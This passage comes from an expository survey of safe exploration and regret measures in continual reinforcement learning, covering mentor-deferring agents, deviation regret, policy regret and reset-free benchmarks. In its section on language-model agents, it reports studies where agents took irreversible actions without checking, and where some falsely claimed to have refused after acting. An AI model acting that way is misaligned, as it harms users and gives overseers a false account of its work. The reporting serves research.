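| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 530,000 | $10^{22}$ |

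At one step a second, $10^{22}$ steps take about 300 trillion years. For a camera image with 10,000 pixels, the bound allows a question at practically every step. It allows so many because the agent has to cover the whole space with questions, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce the number considerably. The number also depends on the diameter, since an agent that keeps moving into new parts of the space has to keep asking.

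They state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One part of it takes a lot of computation, and the agent must observe the full state. The algorithm also needs to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. Regret is measured against the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into B has no regret. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor.

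### A mentor in any computable environment

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee in response to their theorem about destruction. Mentee makes no assumption about states or distances. It considers every environment that a program could simulate and a range of possible mentor policies. When it doesn't defer to the mentor, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. It decides when to defer much as their earlier agent Inq decides when to explore, but Inq carries out the most informative plan itself, while Mentee hands control to the mentor.

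Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, as Inq's probability of exploring does. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Both results hold with probability 1, provided that the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

This guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's *current* history. If Mentee entered B by its own choice, the theorem would still hold, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, a wrong generalisation can still destroy it.

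Mentee did better than Inq and two other explorers on a grid of 100 squares, the only experiment that tested it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and also earned more reward than the mentor. The test favoured Mentee, because the mentor policies it considered were exactly of this type, choosing at random among some of the four directions in each square.

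| | States | What the mentor must do | Guarantee | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finite, $N$ hypotheses | never enter a trap, sometimes act optimally | near-optimal reward as $\gamma \to 1$ | about $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ delegations |
| Maillard and colleagues | finite | run policies the agent chooses | active regret of order $\sqrt T$ | about $\log T$ transitions |
| Plaut and colleagues | infinite, $n$ coordinates | choose actions that also suit similar states | total reward close to the mentor's | about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ queries |
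| Cohen and colleagues | any computable environment | avoid danger, if exploration is to be safe | value at least the mentor's from the current history | a share of steps that goes to zero |

### Software agents that should ask first

Agents based on language models already have to choose between acting and asking. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether these agents recognise when they need help, though the experiments didn't use the algorithms above.

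Many LLM agents act before gathering information. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this "bias for action" in all 19 open-weight models it tested, which typically acted at the first opportunity. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models in four software frameworks on tasks in which the right choice may be not to act. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one should check that such a seat is available before it cancels. Some agents took the irreversible step and then claimed to have refused. The study concludes that knowing when not to act remains an unsolved problem for agents.

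*DelegationBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether a deleted thumbnail can be restored. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Every model asked less often when it carried out the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. A model that judges that it should ask may therefore still act without asking, and tests of its judgement alone make it look safer than it is.

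A program outside the model can instead check whether an action can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) presents a classifier that sorts an agent's proposed actions into five classes of reversibility, R0 to R4. By default, a gate requires approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. The classification relies on backups and recovery commands that the operator must provide, as the deletion of PocketOS's database suggests.

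Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the mentor act rather than approve actions, because a person approving an action must recognise the danger in it. A mentor might never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when asked to approve it.

An agent that is willing to ask still needs some sign that it should. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studied a simulated shop in which more than one customer's record could match a request. When the lookup tool returned only the first match, the newest models treated it as the only one and made changes they couldn't undo. The agent saw the same thing whether one customer matched or two, so no measure of similarity could have separated the two cases. Listing every match made the agents act less often, but it also showed them another customer's data. It worked better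 to have the server check the street the user gave. Truthful users who knew their street then got their requests completed nearly as often as when only one customer matched.

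## Judging an agent by the situations it actually meets

An agent that reaches the fork with no mentor and no prior knowledge can only guess which exit to take. Elelimy and colleagues would judge the agent by how well it acts in the situations that follow, since they think it makes little sense to judge it by that guess. Their measure, *deviation regret*, comes from research on repeated games.

### Regret in repeated games

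Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors many times and picks each move at random with equal probability. Its opponent plays rock in 60% of rounds and each of the other moves in 20%. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the learner averages 0. If it had always played paper, it would have averaged 0.4. If it had switched to paper whenever it was about to play scissors and kept its other moves the same, it would have averaged about 0.27.

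In *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) call such systematic changes to a player's strategy *deviations*. The learner's regret for a deviation is the extra reward it would have earned by applying it in every round, with the other players' moves unchanged. A learner is *hindsight rational* with respect to a set of deviations if its average regret for each of them goes to zero. Morrill and colleagues recommend this standard for games with more than two players, where a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing against opponents who don't follow the same equilibrium.

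The standard is only as demanding as the set of deviations. Always playing paper is an *external* deviation, which ignores what the learner was going to do. In games with many moves per round, deviations can also start or stop partway. Morrill and colleagues compare this to a driver ignoring a recommended route at a single intersection, or from some point until the end of the trip. They prove that no computationally manageable kind of deviation covers all the others, so a learner with no regret of one kind may still have regret of another.

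In all of this, the game starts again every round. An agent with one life never gets a second round.

### Worlds in place of rounds

Elelimy and colleagues replace the rounds with the situations that follow each moment of the agent's life. They model the environment as a history process, which we can write as

$$e : \mathcal H \times \mathcal A \to \Delta(\mathcal O)$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of finite histories, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal O$ are finite sets of actions and observations, and $\Delta(\mathcal O)$ is the set of probability distributions over observations. After a history $h$, what remains is itself an environment, because we can treat $h$ as fixed and consider only what comes next:

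$$e_h(h', a) = e(h \cdot h', a)$$

Here $h \cdot h'$ means $h$ followed by $h'$. Elelimy and colleagues call $e_h$ a *world*. An agent that runs for a million steps passes through a million worlds, entering each only once. At the fork, the first world contains both exits, and every world after a wrong turn contains only region B.

The agent has a set of policies $\Pi$ and a *learning rule* $\sigma$ that picks one of them after each history. A deviation $\phi$ turns each policy in $\Pi$ into another, so $\phi(\sigma)$ describes an agent that learns as before but always acts on the altered policy. Deviation regret after $T$ steps is

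$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb E\big[G_t \mid \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\big] - \mathbb E\big[G_t \mid \sigma, h_{t-1}\big] \Big), \qquad G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

$H$ now stands for the *evaluation horizon*, the number of steps over which the two returns are compared. The first expectation is the return the agent would get in world $t$ if it applied the deviation from then on, and the second is the return if it carries on as it is. Both start from the agent's actual history. Discounting restarts in every world, so late worlds count as much as early ones.

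Average reward favours the agent that idles in A for 0.5 per step over the one that gets 0.2 in B, the most possible there. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a long horizon, and if the agent needs one step to leave the idle state, the first agent has a regret of 4.5 in every world for not deviating to a better state. The second has a regret of 7.2 for taking the wrong exit, but only in its first world. Its average regret over $T$ steps is therefore $7.2/T$, which falls to 0.0072 after a thousand steps and keeps shrinking.

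This does what Elelimy and colleagues want, since the lucky agent that fails to learn gets the worse score. However, they give no learning algorithm guaranteed to reduce deviation regret to zero.

### STAY or SWITCH

Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-state example. The agent starts in state 2 and has two actions. STAY gives a reward of 2 in state 2 and 1 in state 1. SWITCH moves the agent to the other state and always gives −10. The discount factor is 1/2.

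If the agent knew all this, it would stay in state 2 forever, for a discounted return of $2/(1-\tfrac12) = 4$. But it doesn't know, and in a different environment SWITCH might give a high reward, so an agent that never tries it could miss a lot. Suppose it does try and lands in state 1. From there,

$$\text{staying is worth } \frac{1}{1-\frac12} = 2, \qquad \text{switching back is worth } -10 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = -8.$$

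So the agent should stay in the worse state. Elelimy and colleagues see no point in comparing its return of 2 with the 4 it could have had if it had never left the better state, because it can no longer get that return.

For a general discount factor, switching back is better when

$$-10 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \gamma > \frac{11}{12} \approx 0.917.$$

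With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 10 and switching back 8. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying is worth 20 and switching back 28.

The mistake in this example loses a lot of reward but can be reversed. Switching back loses 11 compared with staying and then gains 1 per step, so the agent recovers the loss after 11 further steps. An agent that never switches back gives up nearly a million in reward over a million steps, yet with a discount factor of 1/2 it has no regret for staying. In an earlier version of the paper, Elelimy and colleagues considered dropping the discount and letting $H$ alone determine how far ahead the agent should look. In this example, the agent would then have regret for staying once $H$ reached 13. The choice of horizon therefore determines which recoverable mistakes count as regret.

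### The comparison with policy regret

The main alternative compares the agent with a policy that was in charge from the beginning. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call it *policy regret*. They consider a player who repeatedly chooses an action and an opponent, or adversary, whose choice of payoffs can depend on all the player's past actions. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the player's reward in round $t$. For a fixed alternative action $a$, the two kinds of regret are

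$$\text{external: } \sum_t \big[u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big]$$

$$\text{policy: } \sum_t \big[u_t(a,\dots,a) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big]$$

External regret measures how much better the player would have done by playing $a$ if the adversary had still reacted to the original actions, whereas policy regret accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to $a$.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no player can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their adversary works like the fork. It picks an action that the player might take first, and if the player takes it, every later round is bad. Otherwise, every later round is good. The player's later actions don't affect the outcome, so the player's external regret is zero. With two actions, the adversary can pick the more likely one, and the player's expected policy regret is then at least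 about half the number of rounds.

A guarantee is possible when the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The player repeats one action for a whole batch of rounds, so that the adversary forgets what came before, and the player learns only from the batch's average. An algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt T$ then has policy regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$. With a million rounds, ignoring constants, each batch lasts 100 rounds and the regret is 10,000. Like a communicating MDP, an adversary with limited memory ensures that the player's early mistakes eventually stop mattering.

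Policy regret measures the loss we care about at the fork, but no agent can keep that regret small there. Deviation regret omits this loss, which is why an agent can keep it small.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) object in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that external regret "does not admit any natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive". They give an example in which it is misleading. A player gets 1/2 for repeating an action it has played twice in a row, 1 for breaking such a run, and 0 whenever its last two actions differ. Always playing the same action gives the highest possible total. But the player could have got 1 in any round by breaking the run, so its external regret is 1/2 per round, and it could eliminate that regret only by earning almost nothing.

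Deviation regret largely avoids this problem because it follows a deviation for $H$ steps instead of one. If the player switches to another action and sticks with it, it gets 1 in the first round, 0 in the second, and 1/2 in each round after that. Without discounting, this is no better than not switching when the horizon is two or more steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a long horizon, the apparent advantage of switching is only 0.005.

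Deviation regret ignores the fact that an agent applying the deviation all along would have met different situations. Elelimy and colleagues accept this, but reply that the measure still has a clear meaning, namely how much the agent would prefer to have applied the deviation in the situations it actually met. They add that some off-policy methods similarly evaluate a policy from the states that another policy visited.

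They also point to a result by Arora, Dinitz and colleagues that external and policy regret agree in some games. If both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and barely react to a change in a few recent moves, both also have low policy regret. That condition suits two gradual learners but not the fork, where the environment's response depends entirely on one move.

### Estimating regret for actions not taken

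A deviation's return looks impossible to observe, because the agent didn't apply the deviation. Elelimy and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling. For each step $t$, the estimator

1. adds up the discounted rewards of the next $H$ steps to get $G_t$;
2. computes the weight $W_t = \prod_{i=t}^{t+H-1} \dfrac{\phi(\pi_i)(a_i \mid h_{i-1})}{\pi_i(a_i \mid h_{i-1})}$, where $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy at step $i$;
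3. records $W_t G_t - G_t$.

The average of these numbers is the estimated regret. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts them the other way round, but its proof follows the definition.)

Suppose an agent in state 1 of the earlier example stays with probability 0.9 at each step, and we want to know what always staying would earn over two steps. With probability 0.81 the agent stays twice and earns 1.5, which we weight by $1/0.81$. Otherwise the weight is 0. The weighted return therefore averages 1.5, the same as the return from always staying.

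As at the fork, a single sample can be far off, and the agent gets only one from each world. But given the history so far, each sample is right on average, so the errors tend to cancel over many worlds. An agent can therefore learn its average regret over its life without learning what a deviation would have earned in any particular world. This gives the proposal a statistical guarantee that doesn't require any state to recur.

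The main theorem is that the estimator is *consistent*, meaning that the probability that its error exceeds any fixed size goes to zero as $T$ grows. This result holds in every history process if the agent takes every action with probability at least $c > 0$ at every step.

### How much data the estimator needs

The theorem helps little in practice because the weights can be very large. A weight is a product of $H$ ratios, each of which can be as large as $1/c$, so it can reach $c^{-H}$. With a minimum probability of $c = 0.1$ and a horizon of $H = 20$ steps, that is $10^{20}$.

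If a deviation always chooses an action that the agent takes only 10% of the time, a stretch of 20 steps has a positive weight only if the agent happens to take that action 20 times in a row, which has a probability of $10^{-20}$. At one step a second, the agent would typically wait more than 3 trillion years for such a stretch. Until then, the deviation's estimated return is zero, however good the deviation is.

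The error bound in the proof is even more pessimistic because it depends on the square of the largest weight. With rewards between 0 and 1 and returns of at most 20, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1 with 95% probability only after about $3 \times 10^{43}$ steps.

Small changes in behaviour are much easier to assess. If the agent already stays with probability 0.9, the largest weight for always staying over 20 steps is only 8.2. Elelimy and colleagues note that practical versions could reduce variance by using other forms of importance sampling. The estimator might then help an agent refine what it already does, but the agent can hardly use it to learn that very different behaviour would have been better.

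A second theorem covers infinite horizons with discounting by cutting each return off after a finite number of steps and letting that number grow slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, about 460 steps are needed to get within 1 of the full return, so with $c = 0.1$ the weights can reach $10^{460}$. (The proof drops a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the length of the cut-off returns. That factor matters because the length appears in an exponent, but lengthening the returns more slowly repairs the argument.)

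The condition on $c$ is also dangerous. With $c = 0.1$, a robot in the ring with the trapdoor would have to use the trapdoor on at least a tenth of its visits to room 2, so it would last about ten visits. It could avoid this by considering only deviations that never use the trapdoor, since importance sampling needs data only on actions the deviation might take. But then it couldn't estimate whether using the trapdoor would be a good idea.

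### The Continuing Swimmer

Elelimy and colleagues tested the measure on Swimmer, a simulated robot that moves through a fluid by bending its body. They removed the resets, called the result Continuing Swimmer, and trained PPO on it for 50 million steps with ten random seeds. All ten agents learned for a while and then failed at different times, and by about 20 million steps none was still learning.

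The average reward shows that something went wrong. To find out whether the agents could have done better, Elelimy and colleagues saved copies of each agent's network at several points during training and treated each copy as a deviation. They then compared the best copy's return with the agent's own from various points in its history. Once an agent had failed, the best copy almost always did better. The agent's network could therefore represent a better policy for the situations it was in, but the agent had failed to keep or recover that policy.

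This result also shows that the experiment doesn't test irreversibility, because an earlier copy of the network would have done no better if the swimmer had been in a situation it couldn't escape. The learning algorithm failed, probably through *loss of plasticity*, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes less able to learn. In the resetless Swimmer of Wan and colleagues, a recorded angle drifted until familiar postures looked new. Such drift might have contributed here too, but it can't easily explain why an earlier copy, with less experience of such angles, did better.

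The experiment also doesn't test the estimator. Swimmer's actions are continuous, so no agent can give each of them a probability of at least $c$. The paper doesn't explain how the returns of the saved copies were sampled. If the experimenters restored the simulator to earlier moments and ran the copies from there, they relied on a form of reset that a real swimmer wouldn't have.

### Agents that can't be ranked

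Two agents usually encounter different situations, so an agent's lower deviation regret doesn't mean it is better than the other. Elelimy and colleagues call this a fair objection. They doubt that any intuitive ranking could cover all agents, though a partial ranking might be possible.

Another example with an irreversible choice supports the use of deviation regret. An agent's first action is LEFT or RIGHT. LEFT leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and RIGHT leads to endless games of Go against a strong but imperfect opponent. The agent has no information about either. An agent that goes left by default gets a higher expected return than one that goes right and gradually learns to win most of its games of Go, but that difference depends almost entirely on the uninformed first choice. Deviation regret instead measures whether each agent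 adapts to the game it is in.

The defence works because the agent chooses without knowing what either game is like. If a sign at the start described both games and the agent ignored it, we would want to count that against the agent. But reading the sign would produce a gain only in the first world, and dividing by $T$ makes that gain disappear, so deviation regret does not penalize a careless permanent choice any more than an unlucky one.

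Elelimy and colleagues concede that benchmarks may still have to use expected return to compare agents. Someone choosing which of two agents to deploy has the same need, and will want to know which is more likely to end up in B.

### No regret in a trap

A worse problem is that an agent might reduce its regret by moving to situations where it can't learn anything. Arora, Dekel and Tewari raised this objection to external regret in 2012. A player could find an action that always makes the adversary give the worst payoff in the next round, whatever the player does in that round. Repeating that action would keep the player's regret low, but the player would be "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

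Elelimy and colleagues reply that the evaluation horizon can increase over time, as long as it grows more slowly than $T$. If an agent is stuck in a low-reward region that takes 100 steps to leave, no deviation looks better over a 20-step horizon, but leaving looks better once the horizon is long enough.

But long horizons make the estimator much worse. For the error bound to shrink, $c^{-H}$ must stay well below $\sqrt T$. With $c = 0.1$, this limits $H$ to about 3 steps after a million steps of experience and 6 after a trillion. In the STAY or SWITCH example, staying causes regret only when the horizon is at least 13, so the agent would need at least $10^{26}$ steps of experience for the bound to be informative.

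A longer horizon doesn't help if the place is inescapable. Suppose a robot gets 1 per step in the ring of rooms until it drops through the trapdoor at step 1,000, and gets 0 from step 1,000 on. With a horizon of 20 and no discounting, deviating to avoid the trapdoor would have gained 1 in the world that began at step 981, 2 in the next, and so on up to 20 in the world that began at step 1,000, for a total of 210. It would gain nothing in any later world, because the robot is already in the cellar. After a million steps, the average regret is 0.00021, although the robot has lost 999,001 in reward.

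An agent that falls into a trap and then acts as well as it can from there can still be asymptotically optimal, and its deviation regret still goes to zero. Elelimy and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that if no deviation would have done better along the way, the agent is doing the best it can in the world it found itself in. Deviation regret is a reasonable way to judge how the agent is learning now, but as the only training objective it would give the agent almost no long-run reason to avoid traps.

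### Responses in 2025 and 2026

Later work has adopted the history process more readily than the regret measure. Behdin and colleagues use the history process to describe deployed systems, though they don't think every such system has to keep learning. For example, a checkers program that has provably solved the game would not benefit from more learning.

In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) keep the average-reward MDP as the basis of their case study but change what the agent maximises, so that an agent in a continuing environment takes account of risk as well as mean reward. They require that the agent can calculate risk from a finite stretch of experience and that new observations keep affecting its behaviour. A measure of risk at a fixed final step fails the first requirement if that step is infinitely far off, because the agent would need unlimited memory, and otherwise fails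 the second, because everything after that step is ignored. Their ergodic risk measures are designed to meet both requirements. But a risk calculated from the agent's experience gives no evidence about places it has never been, so at the fork it would describe only one region.

### Benchmarks without resets

Elelimy and colleagues also call for test environments that don't restart, but these remain rare. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 benchmarks and classes only five as reset-free or continuing. One of the five, EARL, still has occasional resets.

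An older example is Jelly Bean World, an endless grid in which an agent collects some objects and avoids others. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) knew of only two papers that had used it. They suggest this is because it runs slowly and needs more memory the further the agent explores.

Their own environment, Forager, avoids this with a grid that wraps around at the edges, so the agent can walk in one direction forever. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and looks for mushrooms, some of them poisonous, which grow back after being picked. Methods for preventing loss of plasticity helped somewhat, but memory of past observations helped more. Even agents with memory did worse than simple search programs written for comparison. This fits the earlier argument that an agent needs a good summary of its history. Elelimy co-wrote the Forager paper, but the benchmark scores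 agents by average reward rather than deviation regret.

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder environment, AgarCL, based on the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a cell that grows by eating food and smaller cells and has to avoid larger ones. As the cell grows, it moves more slowly and its view zooms out, so the agent's success keeps changing the problem. If a larger cell eats it, the agent starts again at its original size, but the rest of the world doesn't reset and the larger cell keeps what it gained.

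DQN, PPO and SAC all failed to learn an effective policy in the full game, even after 160 million frames. In an easier version with more food, PPO learned a reasonable policy. When Mohamed and colleagues froze that policy after 32 or 48 million steps, it performed well at first, but then its performance collapsed. With four opponents instead of eight, a frozen policy kept performing well, so the need for continual learning came from the environment's complexity as well as the absence of resets. When PPO kept learning, its performance eventually declined. Three methods for preserving plasticity prevented this decline, but none achieved strong performance.

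Experimenters can also give an agent extra lives without noticing. They usually choose settings such as the learning rate by running the agent many times and keeping what worked best, which isn't possible when the agent has only one life. In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms all did equally well when tuned over the agent's whole lifetime, but that those designed for continual learning did better than standard ones when tuned on only a fraction of it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore took their settings for the full game from a shorter, similar task.

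Few of these environments allow a permanent mistake. In Forager the mushrooms grow back, and in AgarCL a cell that has been eaten can start again. Lifelong Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to keep hopping while its target speed changes, may come closest to having a real trap. According to Meinert and colleagues, the agent designed for it, LiSP, plans ahead with a learned model to avoid states from which it probably couldn't recover. But LiSP starts with a set of recorded transitions and knows the reward function, so it doesn't have to learn what a fall is like during its only lifetime.
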